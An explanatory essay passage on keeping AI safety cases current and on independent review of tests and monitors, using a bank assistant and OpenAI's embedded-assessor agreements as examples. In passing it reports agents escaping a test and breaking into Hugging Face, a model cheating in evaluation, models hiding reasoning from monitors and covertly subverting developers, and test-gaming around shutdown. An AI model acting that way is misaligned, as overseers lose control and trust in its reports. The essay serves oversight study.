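Abeywickrama and colleagues propose attaching an estimated cost to each piece of evidence and using cost and importance to decide what to renew first. They also propose choosing between a mathematical proof, a simulation and a manual review for each repair. The bank should test the scanner first by planting a hundred disclosures written in the new model's style. This test takes little work, and the result of the full simulated run depends on the scanner's count of disclosures.

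Abeywickrama and colleagues have built only the pre-deployment part of their framework, using an imagined robot that inspects a nuclear store, so the sorting step is still a proposal. They also cite a survey of safety-case practice that found upkeep is mostly manual, costly and error-prone, and that people analysing a change tend to be too pessimistic about its effects. A bank that made this mistake would rerun its permission tests for every new model and have less time for the scanner.

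During the notice period, the manager named in the safety case can keep the old model in service, because its evidence still holds. Once the new model has passed the full run, the bank can give it 5% of conversations for a week, or about 11,500. This trial limits the harm a bad model could do. If the new model disclosed data at ten times the ceiling, the bank would expect about one disclosure that week, compared with 23 if the model handled every conversation. A week without disclosures would be only weak evidence that the model is safe, since even a model that bad would have about a one in three chance of disclosing nothing during the trial.

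If the provider has already switched models without notice, the old approval no longer covers the assistant in use. The manager can let it answer general questions for a few days with no access to account records or to its notes on past conversations. Restoring that access requires new evidence. Neither the testing team, which supplies the results, nor the product team, which suffers when the service is down, should be able to approve an exception. If nobody decides within the time allowed, the software should cut off access automatically.

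### Defeaters, and why an alert cannot repair an argument

A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, the evidence for it, or the step from that evidence to the claim. At the bank, a customer's screenshot of a stranger's payment casts doubt on a claim. Discovering that the scanner misses indirect remarks casts doubt on the evidence. If small businesses start using an assistant that the bank tested on scripts about private customers, the test results are still accurate, but the step from them to a claim about real use is weaker.

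The effect of a defeater depends on how the claim is worded. If the database shows a customer someone else's payment, that refutes a claim that such disclosures never happen, but not a claim that allows several a month.

People can also write down defeaters before anything goes wrong. Herd and Heinemann describe a method by Hawkins and Ryan Conmy in which safety engineers ask what could prove each claim in the argument false in operation, then choose monitors that would detect it. In related work by Ratiu and colleagues, some monitors check the indicators, much as the planted disclosures check the bank's weekly count.

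Software can reopen an argument automatically. In the framework by Abeywickrama and colleagues, it marks a claim as reopened when a monitor detects a violated assumption, or sends the claim for review when a confidence score falls below a threshold such as 0.95. Closing the claim again is harder, because one week under the threshold is weak evidence. Suppose the bank confirms four disclosures in one week and one in the next. The count is back under its threshold, but an assistant that makes disclosures at double the ceiling would still stay under the threshold about one week in six.

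The number four also doesn't identify the cause. The provider may have changed the model, the assistant may have saved notes in the wrong customer's file, or engineers may have improved the scanner so that it now catches disclosures it used to miss. Each cause requires a different response. If notes were misfiled, the bank has to correct the files, fix the software that saved the notes and add a test that would have caught the fault. If the scanner improved, the assistant is no worse than before, but the bank has to withdraw its earlier estimates of the disclosure rate.

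### Keeping a running score of confidence

Herd and Heinemann go beyond reopening a claim and calculate how much confidence it deserves after each new batch of data. They use subjective logic, which divides an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. If *r* observations support the claim and *s* count against it, then

*b* = *r* / (*r* + *s* + *W*)

*d* = *s* / (*r* + *s* + *W*)

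*u* = *W* / (*r* + *s* + *W*)

where *b* is belief, *d* is disbelief and *u* is uncertainty. *W* is a constant, usually 2, that determines how fast uncertainty falls as observations accumulate. The three values always add up to 1, and before any observations uncertainty is 1.

In this formula, "belief" is close to the system's success rate in testing, rather than the probability that the claim is true. Herd and Heinemann give the example of a vision system that detects traffic cones at roadworks. In tests it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, so belief is 2,334/2,442, or 0.956, almost exactly the share of cones it found. These results would make it nearly certain that the system meets a requirement to find 90% of cones, and that it almost certainly fails a requirement to find 99%, but belief would be 0.956 in both cases.

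This difference is very large for the bank. If 300,000 conversations contain 30 disclosures, the disclosure rate is ten times the permitted rate. Counting each conversation as one observation would still give a belief of 0.9999 in the bank's claim, even though the claim is almost certainly false.

The bank could instead count weeks, with a week passing if it has fewer than three confirmed disclosures. Belief is then roughly the share of weeks that pass, which at least falls noticeably when the assistant gets worse. Suppose the first eight weeks all pass, and then nine of the next ten do.

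Herd and Heinemann first combine the two sets of evidence, which here amounts to adding the counts. This alone would raise belief from 0.80 to 0.85 despite the failed week, because nine good weeks came with it. They therefore add a penalty, which moves belief to disbelief in proportion to the disbelief in the new data and leaves uncertainty unchanged. They describe the penalty in words and take the operator from earlier work. The simplest rule that fits the description is

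*b′* = *b* × (1 − *d*ₙₑw) = 0.85 × (1 − 0.083) ≈ 0.78

| Step | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| First eight weeks, all passed | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Next ten weeks on their own, one failed | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| All 18 weeks added together | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| After the penalty | 0.78 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

After the penalty, the one failed week counts as much as about 2.4 failed weeks would in a plain count. Herd and Heinemann want this overreaction because they think a violation should have an immediate effect, while a lack of violations is only weak evidence that builds up slowly.

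Under this rule, the belief score depends on how the bank groups its data. If the bank updated the score every week and the failed week came last, the same 18 weeks would give a score of 0.57 instead of 0.78. A policy of restricting the assistant when the score falls below 0.7 would therefore give different results for the same record, unless the bank fixes the grouping in advance.

The score also recovers without a repair. In one of the cone simulations, belief dropped after a violation and then slowly rose as good readings came in. The bank's score would rise in the same way while the cause of the disclosures was still unknown. After a model swap, the bank would have to discard the old counts, or the new model's score would include the old model's good weeks.

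Herd and Heinemann tested the method on one cone detector in a driving simulator, in a few short scenarios. The software examined ten video frames at a time, and a frame counted as a violation if the detector missed at least half of the cones within a set distance. A detector that missed one cone in four in every frame would never violate this rule, so belief would still rise above 0.956. The simulator also gave the true position of every cone, which nobody has on a real road. The experiment shows that the score moves in the intended directions, but it doesn't test whether a given score means the system is safe enough to use.

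### Machine-readable assertions and a deployment gate

Much of the work in updating a safety case is clerical, such as finding every result that depends on a changed component. *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (Zhao, AAAI 2026) proposes software to do this. Its basic unit is an assertion with six fields: the property, a plain description, the metric, the measured value, the evidence and the context. The evidence field contains a cryptographic fingerprint of the tested component, so an assertion about one version can't be applied to another unnoticed. In one example, an image classifier has a robustness value of 0.85, its accuracy under a specified attack.

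The bank could fingerprint its instructions, its filter and its test set, but not the hosted model, because the provider keeps the weights. If the provider replaced the model without notice, every fingerprint would still match and the software would keep treating the old results as valid. To detect the change, the bank would have to add its own check, such as one on the model's answers to the fixed questions.

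When a component changes, the software finds the assertions that depend on it and recalculates only those. Zhao's case study is a chatbot that looks up documents before it answers. Its 8,000 documents are 95% accurate, and the team adds 2,000 that are 80% accurate. The software records the weighted average, 92%, for the new collection without further tests. That figure is correct for a document picked at random, but if half of the customers' questions concern the new documents, the accuracy customers experience is closer to 87.5%.

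Another rule combines components that work side by side. If two models vote on an answer and have robustness values of 0.8 and 0.6, Zhao suggests giving the pair the lower value, 0.6, as a conservative estimate. The rule would be unsafe if both components had to work. Suppose the chatbot's search finds the right document 80% of the time, and its language model answers correctly 60% of the time. If the failures are unrelated, the chatbot succeeds in 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of cases. Depending on how the failures overlap, the figure could be from 40% to 60%, so the rule would give the best case, 60%. Zhao allows for other rules, but someone has to choose the right one for each connection, and the software can't detect a bad choice.

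Assertions can also depend on one another. For example, the software accepts a score for the chatbot's search only if the search model's training finished properly. Zhao defines a "truthful" system as one with accurate documents and a search that finds them. The chatbot could meet both conditions and still misstate what the documents say, so the gate would need to check its answers too.

The deployment gate compares all the assertions with a written policy and blocks a release that doesn't meet it. After release, a monitoring service keeps adding new assertions. In the case study, the rate of factual errors rises from 2% to 5%. The policy requires an alert to engineers when the rate exceeds 3% and a return to the previous version when it exceeds 4%.

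These figures illustrate the method and don't appear to be measurements. Zhao presents the chatbot as a proof of concept and doesn't report how often the gate stopped a bad release or blocked a good one. Zhao also acknowledges that the method works best for quantifiable evidence. For other questions, Zhao suggests requiring a signed expert review before the gate can open.

DNV, which certifies ships and industrial equipment, proposes a less detailed version of the idea in *AssuranceOps*. Assurance would run alongside the automated pipeline that trains, tests and releases a model. Any relevant event or new evidence would prompt people to ask which claims it affects, what they need to verify again and what they can reuse. In one of its examples, the claim that a ship can navigate safely in fog depends on a vision model that copes with poor visibility and a navigation system that remains robust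 in those conditions.

DNV says that reassessing only the affected modules after a change would avoid costly recertification. It also warns that hazards can come from interactions between the ship, its sensors, its surroundings and its operators. A new vision model might recognise more objects in fog but take longer, so that the unchanged navigation system gets its warnings too late. Retesting only the vision model would miss this problem. DNV reports no trial, so the savings are a prediction by a company that sells assurance services.

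### OpenAI's guidelines for training

A model in training changes with every update to its weights, so a safety case for a training run can go out of date before the run ends. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to have structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is hard when each new level of capability brings new complexity.

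The guidelines described in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* combine measurements with limits on what the model can reach. Under these guidelines, developers should track how often models recognise tests and set thresholds that block further progress. Automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to hide its intentions from monitors. After a safety analysis of the exercise, teams should also have partly trained models attack the closed environments that contain them.

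According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a training run should pause automatically if a high-priority alert about it goes unacknowledged for too long. This is a good default, since a dangerous run won't continue just because an engineer is absent. Those in charge of training would also be held accountable in their performance reviews for the safety case and for incidents. That gives them a reason to take the case seriously, but perhaps also to record fewer incidents.

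Thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thinks the full guidelines would be a great improvement but still would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. One worry is that they rely on listing risks, and a team can work through the whole list and still miss a danger that nobody put on it.

By 18 November, OpenAI also required a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. On 30 November it proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, and the first threshold would be based on whether they can reliably monitor a model. OpenAI suggests perplexity, a measure of how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text,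 as one common benchmark. Every company could use perplexity to decide when it needs a new safety case, but the case would still need separate evidence that the company's monitors work, because perplexity doesn't measure that.

### Whether the argument should start before deployment

Habli, who helped propose dynamic safety cases in 2015, also criticizes how AI developers use the term. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) say that research on frontier AI took the idea from safety engineering but left out much of the method. In their account, a developer typically finishes a model, tests it and argues that it is safe to release because the tests found nothing dangerous. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and crash-free testing is only part of the argument for its safety. Feakins and colleagues also found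 a published example in which no argument connects the evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack.

Developers would begin with hazards, or potential sources of harm. They eliminate the hazards they can, reduce the others and document the remaining risk. A named risk owner then accepts that risk or pays for more protection. For example, a model may produce information about dangerous pathogens because its training data covers biology, and nobody can remove all such material. The developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests, adds another safeguard because the model won't always refuse, and records the remaining risk. The record should include side effects, such as the model becoming more sycophantic.

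The model swap at the bank supports the view of Feakins and colleagues. The decision to enforce permissions in the database still protected customers after the swap, but 300,000 test results about the old model's behaviour no longer applied. A safety case based on design decisions can therefore be easier to maintain. But AI developers can't predict the effects of their training choices nearly as well as engineers can predict how a stronger part will affect an engine, so they will always need to rely heavily on tests. Feakins and colleagues accept that many quantitative methods from safety engineering may struggle with frontier models. Their example argument covers bioweapons and similar dangers, as well as models that only pretend to share their developers' aims. It draws on published research and doesn't assess a particular model, so it can't show that their approach would lead to better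 decisions.

OpenAI's guidelines partly answer the criticism, because they require an argument during training. But they don't cover internal or external deployment, and Feakins and colleagues also object to separate safety cases for separate stages. The rule about graders shows why. Staff can trust a monitor that reads the deployed model's reasoning only if the model didn't learn to disguise that reasoning during training, so the deployment case has to include evidence from the training run.

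Feakins and colleagues also answer Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who argues that safety cases make people reason worse and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout development. This is a fair defence of the method, but Greenblatt also worries about what a company will do once it has decided it wants to release the model.

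### Continue, restrict, roll back or withdraw

When a claim is in doubt, the responsible manager has to decide what to do with the system. Continuing as before is reasonable if someone has answered the defeater. For example, the bank might find that its four "disclosures" were planted examples that had lost their hidden labels. The manager could then leave the assistant running, but the safety case should record the explanation, and the bank would have to repair the labels because the weekly count depends on them.

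Restricting the system gives its operator time to gather evidence. If the bank removes the assistant's access to account records, its safety claim only has to cover what the assistant can still do. While its largest planned training run was on hold in August 2026, OpenAI used smaller runs to study the model's behaviour, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. This work should have a stated goal that determines when the restriction can end, because otherwise people may lift it out of impatience.

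Rolling back to an earlier version works if the latest change caused the fault. In Zhao's case study, the software restores the previous chatbot automatically, but the errors probably occur because customers have begun to ask about topics the documents hardly cover. The previous version would get the same questions and probably have no better documents. The bank also has to check that the provider still offers the old model and that the evidence for it hasn't expired.

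Withdrawing the assistant is right when no version or restriction makes the claim credible. But customers with urgent problems will still need help, so the bank must have enough call-centre staff before it switches the assistant off.

Switching a model off also doesn't undo its earlier work. OpenAI's guidelines recommend that developers be able to trace every use of a misaligned model's output, for example as training data or as grades for another model, so they can remove the effects. At the bank, the withdrawn model's notes would remain in customers' files, and staff would have to find and check them before a replacement model read them.

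## Independent review of the tests and monitors

The bank's manager relies on figures from a scanner, a grading model and a handful of thresholds to decide whether to restrict the assistant. If the scanner misses a common kind of disclosure, the weekly report looks fine and the manager sees no reason to act. Shea Brown, who founded and runs the audit firm BABL AI, argued in May 2026 that someone independent therefore has to review the measurement system. His firm sells such reviews, so he has a financial interest in the conclusion.

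Brown calls the difficulty a bootstrapping problem. If one AI system checks another, somebody has to know that the checker works, and a second checker would need testing too. Brown thinks this can end only with a qualified person who examines past evidence on a particular day. In his view, continuous assurance keeps the point-in-time review but applies it to the tests and monitors, which change less often than the product. ETSI's method fits this description, since people must approve the measurements before the automated cycles begin.

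### Whether frequent checks can replace an audit

Brown is answering people who think that continuous evidence makes periodic audits unnecessary, and they have a reasonable case. A fault that appears at a random time between two annual audits goes unnoticed for six months on average, while a weekly count may reveal it within days. Brown is right that one unverified system can't verify another, but two imperfect checks can still expose some of each other's errors. If the account-number software flags a conversation and the scanner doesn't, staff know that one of them is probably wrong.

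A bank's own tests can't expose a mistake that its staff built into both the tests and the scanner being tested. Suppose the staff plant 100 disclosures and the scanner catches 80. An outside reviewer who hasn't seen those examples writes 50 of her own, and the scanner catches only 25. A gap that large would almost never occur by chance, so her examples probably include kinds of disclosure that the bank's staff didn't think of.

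Her result could change the bank's conclusion. A month with three confirmed disclosures just meets the ceiling if recall is 80%, but at 50% recall the upper limit rises to 1.55 in 100,000. Repeating the bank's own check every week would not have revealed this, because its staff would have kept planting the same kinds of examples.

Independence also matters because the people who run the assistant benefit from a lenient threshold, and automation does not remove that incentive.

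Brown is less convincing when he describes the review as small, well-defined work that takes weeks. That may be true for a bank, but he gives no figures on the cost of these reviews or how often they find faults. Outside reviewers also make mistakes. In August 2026, OpenAI reported that Irregular, one of its external cybersecurity testers, had run evaluations in a misconfigured environment that gave models access to the public internet.

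Reviewers may also have to rely on AI. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated, spending six days on site. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, said the agents' outputs were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. Brown's chain ended with people in this case, but they saw much of the evidence through tools they did not fully trust.

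### What a reviewer has to examine

Brown's list of things to review includes whether the metrics measure what people think they do and whether the thresholds are defensible. A reviewer at the bank would also have to check what the scanner's recall is, what share of conversations it scans, and whether anyone can stop the assistant.

| Part of the apparatus | What the reviewer asks | A test she could run at the bank |
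|---|---|---|
| Metrics | Would the number get worse if customers were being harmed? | Take last year's complaints and see which of them the metric counted |
| Thresholds | How much harm would still pass, and who accepted it? | Convert each threshold into customers affected per month |
| Recall | Does the monitor catch failures that its builders didn't imagine? | Plant her own disclosures without telling the team |
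| Coverage | Does the monitor see every conversation? | Compare the number the provider billed for with the number the scanner read |
| Authority to stop | Can somebody restrict the assistant, and have they done so when they should? | Trace past breaches to decisions, and hold an unannounced drill at a weekend |

Coverage is easy to neglect because a monitor raises no alerts about conversations it never receives. If the provider billed for 1,000,000 conversations and the scanner processed 940,000, the reviewer has to account for the other 60,000. They may have been test traffic, or the bank may have launched a mobile app in March that nobody connected to the scanner.

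The same gaps can occur at a frontier developer. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model. Its two examples are whether the monitors cover all deployments and how the company responds when they find something worrying. To investigate either, a reviewer needs access to the company's records and staff, not just the model.

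Outside review of a developer's tests already happens. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in 2025, it adversarially fine-tuned the model to test whether a malicious actor could push it past the company's danger thresholds. METR (2025) reviewed the experiments' method and results and made 17 recommendations, which went to OpenAI's researchers and its Safety Advisory Group. The review was deliberately narrow. OpenAI set guidelines for which recommendations were in scope, and a nondisclosure agreement required METR to submit its post about the review for approval.

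### Contracted tests, audits and embedded assessors

Outside review comes in several forms, and they give the reviewer very different chances of finding a fault in the apparatus.

| | Contracted evaluation before release | Periodic audit | Assessors embedded in the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Usually a model close to release, reached over the internet | Records, controls and staff within an agreed scope | Unreleased models, training data, monitoring records and some staff |
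| Duration | Often days or a few weeks | Often weeks, repeated each year or after a major change | Six weeks to four months in OpenAI's first pilots |
| Independence | The developer chooses the evaluator and controls access | The audited company usually chooses and pays, under professional standards | The developer approves the people and controls access on its own premises |
| Right to publish | Often needs the developer's approval | Outsiders may see only an opinion or certificate | The assessor's own conclusions, after possible redactions |

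METR's June test of GPT-5.6 Sol is an example of the first arrangement. OpenAI gave METR the final model, a version without guardrails, the model's raw reasoning, and updated answers to a questionnaire about key safety claims. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post. METR still reported Sol's cheating, so the approval requirement doesn't always block unfavorable findings, though readers can't know what an earlier draft contained.

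The weakness of this arrangement is its timing. Apollo Research argues that tests of a final model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo now has an embedded team of its own, so it has an interest in this conclusion.

Some claims about a finished model also depend on how it was trained. If a model never resists being shut down in a test, the developer may have trained it to do well on that test. John Steidley of Palisade Research says that outsiders need the training data to find out whether this happened, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*.

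A periodic audit can cover procedures, but an auditor who comes once a year sees only the records the company kept. Embedded assessors can ask about a strange result while the people who produced it still remember it. But they depend on the company for access to its systems, and may come to see its staff as colleagues.

### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

OpenAI announced its first four embedded assessors on 16 November 2026 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research, METR and Transluce are nonprofit or independent evaluators of AI behaviour, and Goodfire develops tools for analysing models' internals.

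| Assessor | What it examines | Size or length | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months | OpenAI selects the staff Apollo may speak to and can request redactions of confidential evidence |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, including failures that existing tests and monitors missed | A first phase on one run; a broader study of the monitors awaits agreement | OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is narrower than METR's own proposal |
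| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks from early December | No published results about internal-only models; OpenAI can request redactions |
| Goodfire | Models' internals during training | Researchers on site, publishing as the work progresses | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

Transluce's work is the closest to what Brown recommends, because it examines the tests themselves. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will see selected internal evaluations, many transcripts, safety-case documents and at least one model that only OpenAI uses. They can ask for more, and OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the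 full, unredacted findings, so people with power over the company will know about problems withheld from the public.

Apollo has to assess four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests don't elicit it, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI will provide relevant code, datasets, training results and access to intermediate versions of models. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, or for security or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable.

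That last promise is hard for an outsider to enforce. An assessor who is refused material on security grounds usually can't inspect it to check whether the reason is genuine. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, according to the terms thezvi quotes.

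Together, the four assessors will examine OpenAI's tests and at least some of its monitoring. None is checking whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments, which thezvi considers the main job of an embedded evaluator. In terms of the bank's list, nobody has been asked to trace past breaches to decisions. Transluce plans a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would come closer because it includes information on how test results influence decisions to release a model.

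### The promise of employee-level access

In September 2026, after Anthropic had pledged to admit independent evaluators, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give them "employee-like access". Many researchers think the November agreements fall far short of this. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' scopes were very narrow and that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages. She said only two of the organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, who can point out what an outsider has missed. Under Apollo's terms, its assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them but isn't on the approved list, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

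A rule like that protects trade secrets, but it discourages the employee most worth hearing, who believes the company is hiding something and doesn't want a manager to know. Thezvi reports that OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers closely involved in METR's Hugging Face investigation, ostensibly for inappropriately sharing information with outside collaborators. All three see the new terms as a retreat from Altman's promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access during his last week, and asking colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" The three may resent their dismissal, but they had also seen the negotiations or similar work from the inside.

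Transluce itself says that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, cites a standard that METR proposed in October, under which outside experimenters would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. This is less than full access, since most employees can't see everything, and it would be a workable test of Altman's promise.

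OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors could ask to speak to people not on the approved list and request official statements about things they had learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its frontier assurance work, said the company was opening some of its most sensitive tools and models. In its announcement, OpenAI said the terms balance deep access with needs such as security and confidentiality. These are fair reasons for starting with a pilot, but they don't explain why Altman promised employee-like access two months earlier, when the same security problems existed.

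The disagreement sharpened in December, when Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of Apollo's assessment as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation, according to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026). EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that researchers at Nightingale think Apollo may be unable to reach a definitive finding.

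If Meinke is right, Apollo could learn something about whether that part of training rewarded subversion, but hardly anything about whether models have attempted it during internal use. A report that found no problems would then support one of the four claims for one model. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work an essential part of the agreement. The dispute shows why this right matters, since outsiders can at least discuss those limits before the report appears.

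Anthropic made its pledge first but seems to have moved more slowly on embedding. TecnoAndroid wrote in November that OpenAI appeared to be the first to put the idea into practice. Outsiders have examined Anthropic's internal work, however. METR published a report on 5 November about how much AI is speeding up the company's model development, and the findings led to calls for new regulation. NPR treats that report as part of the outside evaluation that came before the embedded programmes, so it is evidence of some openness, but not evidence that Anthropic has kept its pledge.

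### What laws and the White House accord require

Illinois has gone furthest towards requiring regular independent review, with SB 315 mandating annual audits from 2028. Developers now release models so often that an annual audit can't examine each one before customers use it. As in Brown's point about the apparatus, the auditor would do better to examine how a company tests its models.

In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which sets standards for "independent verification organizations", and AB 1405, which creates a registry of evaluators. Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* describes the laws as preparing a profession for work that the state may later make compulsory. A group of experts was due to advise in November on whether California should require embedded evaluators at the most advanced developers,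 and whether it should define an adequate audit.

The voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). OpenAI says its embedded assessments support its commitment under the accord to independent assessments of its safety controls, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Thezvi finds this plausible but notes that OpenAI cited the accord without mentioning Altman's earlier and stronger promise. A company that dropped its assessors would face embarrassment and perhaps a hostile president, but a court could not enforce the accord.

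Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy a law. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan worries more about audits that companies stage to reassure the public, and thinks strong legal requirements can prevent these. A law could address both concerns by specifying what the auditor must see. For example, a requirement to let auditors test the monitors with their own examples is harder to satisfy on paper than a general requirement to "obtain an audit".

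### Who pays the assessors

Bauer-Kahan has heard evaluators say that they must be careful because they want companies "to let us back in". Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares this with the bond market before 2008, when sellers could shop for the rating they wanted. Earlier, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its books, and ignored signs of fraud.

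Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose that the leading developers each pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. They estimate this at roughly $10 million to $50 million for a company that spends $19 billion to $100 billion. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the assessors, rotate them after a set period, and give them a protected way to report interference. Anthropic has endorsed the idea of pooled payment, according to Jefferson Public Radio.

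Reviewers paid by a fund would not risk their fees by writing a harsh report, but they could still lose access. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, which covers only its computing, equipment and workspace. OpenAI must still approve Transluce's staff and can refuse its requests for more access. To protect reviewers' access, developers would also have to give up some control over it, perhaps by letting the fund or a regulator settle disputes.

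An assessor that might one day sell itself to the company it assesses also has a financial reason to stay on good terms with that company, even if nobody pays for the assessment. Thezvi relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. OpenAI's protocols include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods. More than 200 researchers and evaluators have asked for more in a letter that calls for full editorial control and for several groups to get the same access as a company's own safety staff.

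### How few people can do the work

That last request can be met only if there are enough evaluators. Apollo's pilot takes 24 person-months, so a yearly engagement of that size at each of the six companies that signed the White House accord would occupy 12 people full time, and each engagement would cover only one kind of risk. O'Shaughnessy and his colleagues say in their guidelines that a proper evaluation may need experts in privacy, mental health, cybersecurity, bias and physical safety, and should also look at incentives inside the company.

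Some ways of making assessors more independent worsen the shortage of qualified ones. Rotation requires several qualified organisations for each job, and a ban on recent employees of AI companies would exclude many people with the right skills. Koivula and Tlaie suggest formal accreditation, which would help buyers recognise competent assessors but wouldn't train new ones. Siegel-Singh wants evaluators to share their results so that others can judge the quality. Sharing would also keep newcomers from repeating old mistakes.

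AI agents can read far more transcripts than any team of people, but the Hugging Face investigation showed that their work needs a lot of checking. An investigator could plant known incidents among the transcripts and count how many the agents find, as the bank does with its scanner.

Ordinary companies can do part of the review more cheaply. The bank, for example, could exchange planted disclosures with another bank once a quarter. Each would get examples that its own staff hadn't written. The customers in them would be fictitious, so neither bank would need to see the other's records. They would still need an outsider to judge their thresholds, since both banks may prefer lenient ones.
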